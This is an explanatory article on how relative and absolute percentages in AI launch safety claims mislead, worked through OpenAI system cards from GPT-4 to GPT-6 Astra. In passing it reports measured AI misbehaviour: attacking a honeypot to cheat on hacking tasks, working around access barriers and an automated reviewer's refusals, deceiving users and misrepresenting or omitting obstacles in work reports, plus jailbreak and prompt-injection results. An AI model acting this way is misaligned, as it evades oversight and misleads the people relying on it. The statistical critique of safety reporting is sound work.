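# Relative and absolute figures in the safety claims of AI model launches

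## What "82% less likely" says and what it leaves out

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually publish safety results when they release a new model. The headline results go into a launch announcement and the details into a system card, a technical document on the model's safety. Many of these results are percentages showing how much less often the new model does something unwanted than an older one. Such a percentage can describe a large change or a tiny one. Medical researchers know this problem from experiments on how people read claims about treatments.

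When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote on the launch page that the model was "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, "on our internal evaluations". Disallowed content included hateful, harassing, violent and adult material. The company still uses relative figures like this. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour as the model before it, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

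### Rates, reductions and percentage points

A *failure* is a response that the developer's grader or a human reviewer marks as unsafe or undesired. The *comparator* is the earlier model or version against which the developer measures the improvement, in this case GPT-3.5. The *base rate* is how often the comparator failed, on a stated set of prompts or in real use. Given the base rate (the old rate) and the new model's rate, there are two ways to express the improvement:

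absolute reduction = old rate − new rate

relative reduction = (old rate − new rate) ÷ old rate

The absolute reduction is measured in *percentage points*, the unit for the difference between two percentages. If a failure rate falls from 10% to 8%, the absolute reduction is 2 percentage points and the relative reduction is 20%. Shortening "2 percentage points" to "2%" changes the claim, because a 2% relative reduction would only lower the rate to 9.8%.

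The absolute reduction equals the relative reduction multiplied by the old rate. From a relative reduction alone, you can work out only the ratio of the two rates. "82% less likely" means that the new rate is 18% of the old one, whatever the old rate was.

In one invented case, the old model fails on 50% of responses and the new model on 9%. In another, the old model fails on 0.05% and the new one on 0.009%. Both are reductions of 82%. Over 100,000 responses, however, the new model produces 41,000 fewer failures in the first case, leaving 9,000, and 41 fewer in the second, leaving 9. A developer could truthfully put "82% less likely" on the launch page in either case, and a reader could not tell from it whether the old model was dangerous or whether the new one is safe.

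### What OpenAI published about the 82%

OpenAI gave no rates on the launch page. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's longer research post for the same release, repeats the 82% and claims that GPT-4 responds to sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, in line with company policy "29% more often", which is also a relative figure, but for successes. Three weeks later, OpenAI repeated the 82% in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) without the words "on our internal evaluations". The omission matters because those words were the only sign on the launch page that the number came from a test and not from watching what users did.

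OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the fullest account. It has the same sentence beside a bar chart of the "rate of incorrect behavior" on sensitive and disallowed prompts. The bars have no printed values, so readers have to estimate the two rates behind the 82% by eye.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* repeats the chart, with a caption describing the prompts as a "challenging" set that attempts to elicit unsafe or sensitive outputs. The vertical axis is marked from 0% to 50%. If no bar rises above the top mark, the comparator failed on at most half of the disallowed prompts, and an 82% reduction leaves GPT-4 failing on at most 9% of them. The scale also suggests that failures on this test were common, since bars of a fraction of one per cent would be barely visible on it. This is weaker evidence than a printed number because the tallest bars may belong to the sensitive prompts, while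 the 82% concerns the disallowed ones. Still, the base rate on the test was probably not small, and it was surely closer to the first invented case than to the second.

The 82% sentence compares GPT-4 with "GPT-3.5" without specifying a version. The chart has bars for two older models from that family, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The choice of version can change a result considerably. In a separate test, OpenAI reports that human raters preferred GPT-4 to one GPT-3.5 version on 70.2% of prompts, but to GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 61.1%.

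The claim also leaves out what counts as a failure. The launch sentence refers to responding to a request, while the chart shows "incorrect behaviour". OpenAI's description of the method says that classifiers and human analysts judged whether the generated text contained the unwanted content. A neighbouring chart uses another measure, the share of outputs flagged by the company's automated moderation tool. These measures can give different results. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, for example, its grading rubric distinguished a refusal in the desired style from an evasive or rambling one. A count of "incorrect behaviour" that included the rambling refusals would be higher than a count of harmful answers, and the relative reduction could be larger or smaller.

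In the same paragraph as the 82%, OpenAI reported another safety result in a much more useful way. On RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of 100,000 sentence snippets from the web that researchers use to see whether a model continues them with toxic text, GPT-3.5 produced toxic output 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73% of the time. With both levels in print, the rest is arithmetic:

- absolute reduction: 6.48 − 0.73 = 5.75 percentage points, or 5,750 fewer toxic outputs per 100,000
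- relative reduction: 5.75 ÷ 6.48 = 89%

OpenAI gave the rates for both models, so readers can see that, on those web snippets, the old model produced toxic continuations in a minority of cases and the new one did so rarely. "89% less likely to produce toxic text" alone would have sounded slightly more impressive than the 82% figure but given readers far less information. Web snippets differ from what people type into a chatbot, so the two rates don't show how often users of either model would have encountered toxic text.

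### Base rate on a test, base rate in use

Claims such as "82% less likely" involve two base rates. The *base rate on a test* is the share of the comparison model's responses to a chosen set of prompts that were failures. The *base rate in use* is the same share among the responses that ordinary users received. For GPT-4's disallowed-content result, OpenAI showed the first only as bars in a chart, which readers have to measure to get a figure, and did not give the second.

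The two can differ by orders of magnitude. On a test of disallowed requests every prompt is an occasion for failure, whereas in ordinary use most people ask for recipes, code or help with an email. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one request in 1,000 asks for disallowed content, that such requests are as hard to handle as the test prompts, and that the model never fails on anything else. Then

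base rate in use = 1/1,000 × base rate on the test

and a model that fails on 50% of test prompts fails on 0.05% of responses in use. Its successor, at 9% on the test, fails on 0.009% in use. These are the two invented cases from above. They can describe the same pair of models, counted once over the test prompts and once over everything that users asked.

The example also shows the best argument for relative figures. The unknown share of disallowed requests multiplies both rates, so it cancels out of the ratio. A developer who doesn't know how often users make such requests can therefore still report an 82% reduction, and under the example's assumptions that reduction carries over to real use. But if users' real requests are easier or harder than the test prompts, or of a different kind, the ratio may change along with the rates themselves.

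Later results from OpenAI show how much failure rates depend on the choice of prompts. Its system cards for newer models report a score called "not_unsafe", which the *o1 System Card* (2024) defines as the share of responses that an automatic grader finds free of unsafe output under company policy. Subtracting the score from 100% gives a failure rate. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports these scores for two older models, GPT-4o and o1, on three sets of prompts. The failure rates and reductions below are calculated from those scores.

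| Prompt set | GPT-4o failures | o1 failures | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 point |
| Challenging | 17% | 8% | 53% | 9 points |
| WildChat | 5.5% | 2% | 64% | 3.5 points |

GPT-4o has three base rates here, and the highest is more than eight times the lowest. The relative reductions on the standard and challenging prompts are almost equal, but the absolute reductions differ by a factor of nine. The 50% reduction is uncertain because OpenAI rounded the scores, so a reported fall from 2% to 1% could be anything from no change to an 80% reduction. None of the three sets of prompts should be taken to represent ordinary use. Even a set of recorded conversations can be unusually difficult, as when OpenAI picked the 200 conversations with the highest scores in each category of its moderation tool.

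Researchers outside the company found a set of prompts that reversed the comparison. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, wrote 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly, put them to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and labelled every response by hand. The March version of GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions, and the March version of GPT-3.5 answered 2%. GPT-4 was therefore about ten times more likely to answer these questions in the same month as the "82% less likely" claim. By June the figures were 5% for GPT-4 and 8% for GPT-3.5.

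Chen and colleagues then put the same questions inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Their jailbreak told the model to play an amoral character. The March versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 100% and 78% of the questions, a relative reduction of 22%. For the June versions, the rates were 96% and 31%, a relative reduction of 68%. Depending on the model versions and whether the questions were asked plainly or inside a jailbreak, the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 ranged from a tenfold increase to a reduction of two thirds. This makes it hard to treat the 82% as a property of GPT-4 in general. The results don't refute the 82%, because a hundred questions is a small sample and "answered directly" is a different test from OpenAI's.

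The rule for counting failures has a similar effect. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of how models refuse unsafe requests, counts a fulfilled request as a failure. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of requests and a version of GPT-3.5-turbo 11%, although OpenAI had spent more effort on GPT-4o's safety. *SORRY-Bench* attributes much of the difference to a change of policy. OpenAI had decided that its models should, for instance, discuss sex in scientific or medical contexts and give information on legal, medical and financial topics. Many of the responses that the benchmark counts as failures were therefore ones that OpenAI wanted.

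Developers also replace their tests with harder ones, which raises base rates for a reason unrelated to users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, recent models score close to perfectly on the standard disallowed-content test, so the company built a harder one. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was building the harder set around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. Choosing prompts this way guarantees that the older models fail often, and it may make a new model look better than it is if it merely fails on different prompts. OpenAI warns that the "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", meaning the conversations real users have with a released model. The 2023 launch page had no such warning.

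To judge a claim like "82% less likely", a reader needs to know how often the failure happened before, how often it happens now, which prompts the developer used to measure it, and how many users encounter such cases.

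## Identifying which kind of figure a launch announcement gives

Launch announcements differ in how many of these facts they contain, and the wording usually shows which ones are missing. One result from the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is enough to show the options. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, covers a test of whether a model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed 12.2% of the time and Astra 4.2%. There are at least five ways to report this:

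- relative change alone: "66% less likely"
- both levels: "down from 12.2% to 4.2%"
- percentage-point change without levels: "down 8 points"
- ratio: "three times less likely"
- new level without the old one: "only 4.2% of the time"

OpenAI used the ratio in the text and printed the two rates in a table at the end of the page.

A reader can work out the other four versions only from the one that gives both rates. The relative change and the ratio can be calculated from each other, but neither is enough to work out the two rates, and nor is a point change. A fall of 8 points could be from 90% to 82%, a relative reduction of 9%, or from 9% to 1%, a relative reduction of 89%. A user who reads "only 4.2%" learns how often the new model fails on the test, but not whether it is any better than the old one.

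You can classify a safety claim by counting the failure rates in it. Two rates give the old and new levels, and one gives only the new level. If there are none, the number describes a change, and its unit (per cent, percentage points or "times") shows which kind.

The per cent sign can mislead because writers also use it for percentage points. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI's launch page for a model released in December 2025, describes GPT-5.2's average score on a set of spreadsheet tasks as "9.3% higher" than its predecessor's, "rising from 59.1% to 68.4%". That is a rise of 9.3 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. The slip is harmless because the page gives both scores, but someone who knew only the old score and the "9.3%" would have calculated a new score of 64.6%.

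### GPT-5.2: a relative headline with the levels in an appendix

On the same page, OpenAI marks one figure as relative. It reports that responses with errors were "30%rel less common" with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking on a set of de-identified ChatGPT queries. The "rel" keeps readers from mistaking this for a fall of 30 percentage points, which is useful because the page elsewhere uses a bare per cent sign for points.

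The levels are in an appendix, as shares of answers without errors. Subtracting them from 100% gives the failure rates, where a failure is a response in which another AI model detected an error:

- with web search: from 8.8% to 6.1%, a fall of 2.7 points, or 31%
- without web search: from 12.7% to 12.0%, a fall of 0.7 points, or about 5.5%

The headline claim holds for answers with search turned on, but the improvement almost disappears without search. A caption under the claim mentions that search was on and reasoning effort was at its maximum, but not how much the improvement depends on search. GPT-5.2 also had a new, higher maximum reasoning setting that GPT-5.1 lacked, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, and users who choose a lower setting may not get that part of it.

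OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes a much weaker claim than the launch page. It describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors at avoiding factual errors, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. This may not be the same test as the launch page's. Both use ChatGPT queries and a model as the grader, but the launch page counts responses "with errors", while the card counts responses with at least one *major* factual error and, separately, the share of individual claims that are wrong. OpenAI doesn't link the two results in either document.

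The two descriptions need not conflict, because the appendix figures fit both. Going from 91 error-free answers in 100 to 94 is a slight improvement, and going from 87 to 88 is "on par". The same 2.7-point change sounds like progress when reported as a 30% cut in errors, and like a near tie when reported as a change in accuracy.

The card shows its overall error rates in charts. Its text gives only one hallucination rate, with no earlier rate for comparison. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking stayed below 1% in each of five fields, including law and finance. The sentence doesn't specify the unit, which probably differs from that of the 6.1% on the launch page. Comparing the two figures could therefore wrongly suggest that the model is far more reliable on legal questions than in general. OpenAI notes on the launch page that error rates are far lower per claim than per response, since most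 responses contain many claims. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, roughly one in ten responses that make ten claims will contain an error.

### GPT-6 Astra: both levels, on a very unusual test

In the introduction to the GPT-6 Astra launch page, OpenAI gives absolute rates for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a new test, Sol "without production safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is far better than "82% less likely" because it includes two rates, a named comparator and a condition.

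It still needs the system card, where OpenAI explains that the test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a model to break into software and retrieve a hidden "flag". The testers planted a second, easier flag in the system that runs the test, where the model should not look. Attacking this decoy, or honeypot, counts as a failure. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which difficult ExploitGym problems played a central part.

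The 48% is therefore the rate at which Sol cheated on a nearly hopeless hacking task when a shortcut was available, not the share of ordinary jobs in which it did something it wasn't allowed to do. Giving both absolute rates shows how large they are, but it also makes it easier to mistake a rate on challenging prompts for a rate in ordinary use, because 48% looks more like a fact about the model than "half as likely" does.

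The comparator's rate also differs between the documents. It is 48% on the launch page and 55.4% in the card, at maximum reasoning effort. The 48% presumably comes from another setting, though the page doesn't explain the gap and the card's account of the test doesn't mention the 48%. The difference doesn't affect the relative reduction, which is 100% whenever the new rate is zero and the comparator's rate is above zero.

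Readers can also take a zero as a broader assurance than the test supports. OpenAI cautions in the card that the test covers two planted services in unusually hard challenges and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. A result from a related test supports this caution. When faced with a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, Astra still looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, though this was a large improvement on Sol's 64%. The launch page's closing table of alignment scores does not include this result.

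The choice of setup matters as much as the choice of test. OpenAI reports results for computer tasks in which a careless model could leak data or make an unauthorised payment. A failure here is an unintended harmful outcome. On the launch page OpenAI gives rates with and without Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands. The card has a similar test, with and without a policy that instructs the model to ask the user before consequential steps. The reductions from Sol to Astra work out as follows:

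- launch page, no Auto-review: 22.0% to 2.4%, down 19.6 points, or 89%
- launch page, with Auto-review: 4.3% to 1.8%, down 2.5 points, or 58%
- card, no confirmation policy: 18.8% to 3.4%, down 15.4 points, or 82%
- card, with the confirmation policy: 8.0% to 3.0%, down 5 points, or 63%

The confirmation policy is the default for users, so the last line is the closest to the product people use. It shows a much smaller improvement than the line above it because safeguards had already prevented many of Sol's failures, leaving fewer for the new model to prevent. OpenAI could truthfully have written "82% less likely" again, but the figure would have described a configuration that ordinary users don't get.

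OpenAI could also have compared Astra with another company's model. On the launch page's test without Auto-review, OpenAI measured a failure rate of 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Against that model, Astra's relative reduction is 75% rather than 89%. OpenAI used a generic setup for these comparisons but notes that each provider's safeguards and tools still differ, so the 75% figure is less reliable than the comparison between two OpenAI models.

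### Points without levels

The clearest recent examples of point changes come from tests of dangerous abilities, where a higher score is worse. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 8 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking at finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, but 11 points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which can work across several context windows. If OpenAI had given only one of these comparisons, readers would have seen only a rise or only a fall in hacking ability. The test had 34 challenges, so 8 points is about three challenges.

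*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 22 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench Internal Port, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI gave this increase as a reason for tighter safeguards. The relative increase depends on the starting score. A rise from 5% to 27% would mean more than five times as many successful attacks, while a rise from 75% to 97% would mean 29% more.

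Looking up the old model's score is risky. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to its launch page, and no model can score 22 points above that, so "Internal Port" must be a different test. Astra scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench built from flaws found between June and August 2026, but "Internal Port" may differ from that version too. Neither score can safely stand in for the missing level.

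### Ratios

"Three times less likely" is awkward arithmetic, since taking away one times the old rate already leaves nothing. Readers have to understand it as "one third as likely". A model that fails *k* times less often has a relative reduction of

1 − 1/*k*

so that three times less is 67%, four times less is 75% and ten times less is 90%. Astra's actual ratio was 12.2 ÷ 4.2, or 2.9.

Ratios make the difference between two large reductions look dramatic. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Sol's rate of misrepresenting its work in coding tasks exceeds Astra's "by 4x", and that its rate of failing to admit that a search tool was unavailable exceeds Astra's "by 10x". These are reductions of 75% and 90%. If "exceeds by 4x" means that Sol's rate is five times Astra's, the first reduction is 80%, but OpenAI presumably meant four times. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty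 and warns that the rates are not those of real use. This warning applies to the models' underlying rates, although the sentence reporting the coding result gives only their ratio.

Occasionally a "times less" figure compares a model's behavior on a test with its expected behavior in normal use. The GPT-5.2 card includes a test for harmful stereotypes, which compares responses to users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI chose prompts that were ten times as difficult as normal traffic, and therefore expects its models to be "about ten times less biased" in typical use. It divides the measured score by ten before reporting it. The tenfold ratio is an assumption about how the test differs from real use, not a measure of improvement over the last model. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 Thinking generally on par with GPT-5.1 Thinking.

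### One new level

In the same card, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive "1.6% of the time" in production traffic, "significantly lower than GPT-5.1 and slightly lower than GPT-5". Deception here includes fabricated citations and false reports of having run a tool. The figure comes from automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in large samples of traffic from a pre-release trial. It is one of the most useful numbers in either document for judging harm, because it describes real use. But the sentence doesn't include the rate for either earlier model, so "significantly lower" could mean 1.6% against 2% or against 10%.

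A claim that something never happened also belongs here. On the Astra launch page, OpenAI writes that the model "never attempted to circumvent" a refusal by Auto-review. The closing table gives a rate of 0.29% for Sol, so the improvement looks tiny. The card gives Sol's rate as 5% because it counts more kinds of behavior as failures. In nearly all of that 5%, Sol retried much the same command after a refusal, although its instructions forbade this. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in the reviewer's configuration, which appears to be what the launch page measures. By the card's broader definition, the absolute reduction was 5 points, about seventeen times the 0.29 points on the launch page, so the announcement understated the improvement.

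### A sample of claims

The table collects claims discussed above and adds two more. All come from OpenAI. They illustrate the formats but do not survey the industry or show whether Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta disclose more or less than OpenAI. Levels are failure rates unless otherwise noted.

| Claim | Kind | Comparator | Prompts | Levels, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 page: responses with errors "30%rel less common" | Relative change | GPT-5.1 Thinking | ChatGPT queries, search on | 8.8% and 6.1%, from the page's appendix |
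| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra safety overview: "roughly half as many flags" | Relative change | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 54,000 internal coding tasks | None in the overview |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra page: went beyond the authorised target | Both levels | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | Hardest hacking tasks, with decoys | 48% and 0%, in the sentence |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card: resistance to hidden instructions | Both levels | Not named in the sentence | Automated attacks | 96.23% and 99.79% resisted, in the sentence |
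| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 card: 8 points better at exploiting web flaws | Points | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34 hacking challenges | None in the sentence |
| Rojas, on GPT-6.2 Astra: 22 points higher on a hacking benchmark | Points | GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench Internal Port | None in the article |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra page: "three times less likely" to misstate its abilities | Ratio | GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal test | 12.2% and 4.2%, in the closing table |
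| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 card: deceptive "1.6% of the time" | New level | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, without rates | Production traffic before release | New level only, in the sentence |

The result on hidden instructions concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants commands in a web page or document for the model to find. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that the model resisted, which rose from 96% to almost 100% and looks like a small improvement. The same change is a 94% relative reduction in successful attacks, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

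A separate test of such attacks by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, also gives both levels, but it estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI reports that this rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Astra's 0.21% and 8.5% come from different attacks and different ways of counting, so neither can be used to correct the other. A rate over many attempts better describes how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

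### From system card to announcement to press

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short post published with GPT-6 Astra, also makes the claim about flags from simulated coding tasks inside OpenAI. The full card gives a more exact figure, about 53% fewer flags, and adds that the overall prevalence of such behaviour is "very low". That phrase is the only indication in the text of how large the halving is in absolute terms. The overview omits it, along with the card's caution that the simulation is a better guide to risk within OpenAI than to safety among outside users.

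On the GPT-5.2 launch page, OpenAI claims that both GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, and GPT-5.2 Thinking give fewer undesirable responses in sensitive conversations, and it prints the scores. Assuming that these are shares of acceptable responses, as in the system card, GPT-5.1 Thinking failed on 31.6% of the mental-health prompts and GPT-5.2 Thinking on 8.5%. On emotional reliance, however, the Instant version's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 6.2%.

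A reader of the page could also believe that the old model mishandled almost a third of real conversations about mental health. OpenAI warns in the card, but not on the page, that these prompts are deliberately difficult and unrepresentative of average traffic. It also doesn't mention on the page that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, which it attributes partly to grading errors and partly to what appears to be a real regression.

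A system card does not always put numbers in its summary either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), goes through the highlights at the front of the November 2026 card. In his list, the new models performed "similarly" to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, were "more likely" to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, and showed regressions in jailbreak resistance. OpenAI deserves credit for putting bad news at the front, but a comparison in words is even less informative than a relative figure because it gives only the direction of the difference. Mowshowitz is also not reassured by "similarly". He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he treats equal scores as a decline.

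Press coverage often omits the conditions attached to a claim. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* describes errors as "30 percent less common". Omitting "rel" matters little, because "less common" already suggests a relative change. More importantly, the article omits the set of queries, the search tool and the fact that AI models did the grading. Readers who use ChatGPT without search would not learn that their own improvement is closer to 5.5%. The article also wrongly attributes a comparison score of 38.8% on another benchmark to GPT-5.1, when OpenAI's table lists it for GPT-5.

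Two reports on GPT-6 Astra handled the numbers better. Fast Company Middle East kept both rates for the honeypot test, the words "without production safeguards" and the detail that the model faced a difficult or impossible task. The Next Web (2026) printed the 12.2% and 4.2% instead of "three times less likely", but called them the model's "hallucination rate". Most readers would take that to mean false statements of any kind, whereas the test covers claims about the model's own capabilities. Timing can also matter. The Next Web published on September 4, the day after launch, and OpenAI didn't expand the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests until September 9.

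A short relative headline can be reasonable when a full card backs it up. A launch page covers dozens of results for people who mostly want to know whether the new model is better, and a relative figure conveys that in a few words. Test levels in a headline can mislead too, as the 48% might. The arrangement can work, as in the GPT-5.2 error claim, where the figure is marked as relative, a caption gives the conditions, and both levels appear further down the same page.

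The arrangement works only if someone checks the card and can match the headline to a result in it, which was hard even for that claim. MacRumors' readers got the 30% without the appendix. Including "from 8.8% to 6.1%, with search on" would have added seven words to OpenAI's sentence.

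## Recovering the missing rates and converting between formats

When an announcement gives only a change, a reader can often recover the rates behind it from the system card or from a second report of the same result. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the row or chart in the system card that matches the claim, with the same models, prompts and definition of failure.
2. Write down both levels and the number of responses behind each.
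3. Convert the levels into a relative and an absolute reduction.
4. If a number is missing, work out the highest and lowest values it could have.

Matching the claim to a row can be hard even in a short document. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model in three pages. According to its introduction, the October update cut responses that fall short of desired behaviour in conversations about distress by "65-80%". In the four table rows on such conversations, unsafe responses fell by 90% for mental health, 95% for emotional reliance, 47% for self-harm intent and 44% for self-harm instructions. None of these is between 65% and 80%, so the introduction's figure probably comes from a different count. The table measures disallowed content, a narrower category than responses that fall short of "desired behaviour", so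 its rates can't be used as the ones missing from the introduction's claim.

Subtracting a score from 100% gives the failure rate only if every response is either a success or a failure. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the October model answered 44% correctly and hallucinated on 52%. The other 4% were presumably questions it declined to answer. Subtracting the accuracy from 100% would overstate the hallucination rate as 56%.

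### Two figures give the third

Any two of the base rate, the relative reduction and the absolute reduction determine the third. A reader who has both reductions but neither rate can therefore recover the old one:

base rate = absolute reduction ÷ relative reduction

This is useful for launch claims because it can combine two incomplete statements of the same result. It also works for increases, with the rise in place of the reduction.

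GPT-4's factuality claim is an example. Next to the 82% figure on the launch page, OpenAI described GPT-4 as "40% more likely to produce factual responses" than GPT-3.5. In the technical report, OpenAI instead put GPT-4 19 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5 on its internal, adversarially designed factuality tests. Neither document prints the two scores. The longer research post connects them: there, OpenAI used almost the same sentence as in the technical report, but with "40% higher" in place of the 19 points. The two figures therefore describe the same test, and the scores follow:

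- GPT-3.5's accuracy: 19 ÷ 0.40 = 47.5%
- GPT-4's accuracy: 47.5 + 19 = 66.5%
- errors: from 52.5% to 33.5%, a relative reduction of 36%

GPT-4 still got about a third of these questions wrong, which nobody could have guessed from "40% more likely".

The recovered scores are estimates. If OpenAI rounded both figures to the nearest whole number, GPT-3.5's accuracy was between 45.7% and 49.4%, and the reduction in errors was between 34% and 39%. The test also had nine categories, and if OpenAI calculated a relative gain for each and then averaged them, dividing 19 by 0.40 only approximates GPT-3.5's accuracy.

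### Counting successes or failures

OpenAI's launch sentence counts failures for disallowed content and successes for factuality. Counting errors would have turned the 40% into 36%, which is a small difference because GPT-3.5 was right about half the time. The difference is much larger when the old model already does well. In the addendum, the score for self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933, which OpenAI could have reported in three ways:

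- 6.8% more safe responses (5.9 ÷ 87.4)
- 47% fewer unsafe responses (5.9 ÷ 12.6)
- 5.9 percentage points more safe responses

All three have the same numerator, the 5.9 points. Only the denominator changes. The reduction in failures is therefore larger than the gain in successes by a factor of

old success rate ÷ old failure rate

which is 87.4 ÷ 12.6, or about 7, in this case. For a model that is safe 99% of the time, the factor is 99.

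Some researchers use a third kind of ratio, the *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a safe response to the self-harm prompts rose from 6.9 to 13.9, so the odds ratio is 2.0. The table shows how the measures compare when a new model fails half as often as the old one.

| Safe responses, old and new | Fewer failures | More safe responses | Absolute change | Odds ratio |
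|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 75% | 50% | 50% | 25 points | 3.0 |
| 90% → 95% | 50% | 5.6% | 5 points | 2.1 |
| 99% → 99.5% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 2.0 |
| 99.9% → 99.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.05 points | 2.0 |

An odds ratio has the advantage that counting failures instead of successes only inverts it, so 2 becomes ½. But people easily mistake odds for probabilities. GPT-4's factuality result has an odds ratio of 2.2, which a launch page could have misreported as "more than twice as likely to be factual", when the model was only 40% more likely.

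Medical statisticians have argued about which outcome to count since at least 1958, when the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps published a paper on whether to "count the living or the dead". Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* that doctors often multiply a patient's baseline risk by a relative risk from a trial, which for some baselines gives a risk above 100%. Similarly, if a model is already right 80% of the time, making it "40% more likely to be factual" would give an accuracy of 112%. Reducing its errors by 36% would give 87%, which is possible.

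*Shall we count the living or the dead?*, a 2021 paper that borrows Sheps's title, concludes that, under certain assumptions about how a treatment works, the ratio of bad outcomes stays stable between settings if the treatment lowers risk. If the treatment raises risk, the ratio of good outcomes stays stable instead. By analogy, a developer should use the ratio of failure rates when a change makes a model safer and the ratio of safe-response rates when it makes the model less safe. Nobody has shown that safety training meets the paper's assumptions, so this is only a reasonable default.

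A relative increase can't be calculated when the starting failure rate is zero. On image prompts about planning attacks, the score reported in the addendum fell from 1.000 to 0.995, so failures rose from 0% to 0.5%. For medical studies with zero events, the recommendations listed in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* include reporting only the absolute difference, which here would be 0.5 percentage points.

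### What a single figure still rules out

A relative gain in successes is more informative than a relative reduction in failures because the new success rate can't exceed 100%:

old success rate ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + relative gain)

OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 followed company policy on sensitive requests "29% more often" than GPT-3.5, without giving either model's rate. Since GPT-4 can't have followed the policy more than 100% of the time, GPT-3.5 can't have followed it on more than 1 ÷ 1.29, or 78%, of those prompts, so it failed on at least 22%. If GPT-3.5 failed on at most 50%, as the axis of OpenAI's chart suggests, the improvement was between 14.5 and 22.5 percentage points.

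### When a test finds no failures

Rates recovered in this way come from a sample of responses, so the model's true rate may differ. This is clearest when the new rate is zero. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and its responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

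The rule comes from medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also want drug companies to use it for side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. They prefer this upper limit to a frequency based on how many people happened to report the problem.

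Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to AI safety tests. A model that fails on none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of that size would show no failures 59% of the time.

Even this upper bound is optimistic when many prompts are variations on a few templates, since a model that handles one variation tends to handle the others. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation between them, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. The 520 prompts would then count as roughly 150 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 2%.

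A "100% reduction" can therefore rest on very few cases. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages, reports that new safeguards cut the success rate of four types of attack "from 35.7% to 0%", but doesn't give the number of attempts. The smallest number that produces 35.7% is 14, with five successful attacks. If there were only 14 attempts with the new safeguards, the true rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. (The rule of three gives 21%, but it is too rough for so small a sample.) With 140 attempts, the upper limit would be about 2%. The number of attempts matters in the same way for GPT-6 Astra's fall from 48% to 0% on the honeypot test.

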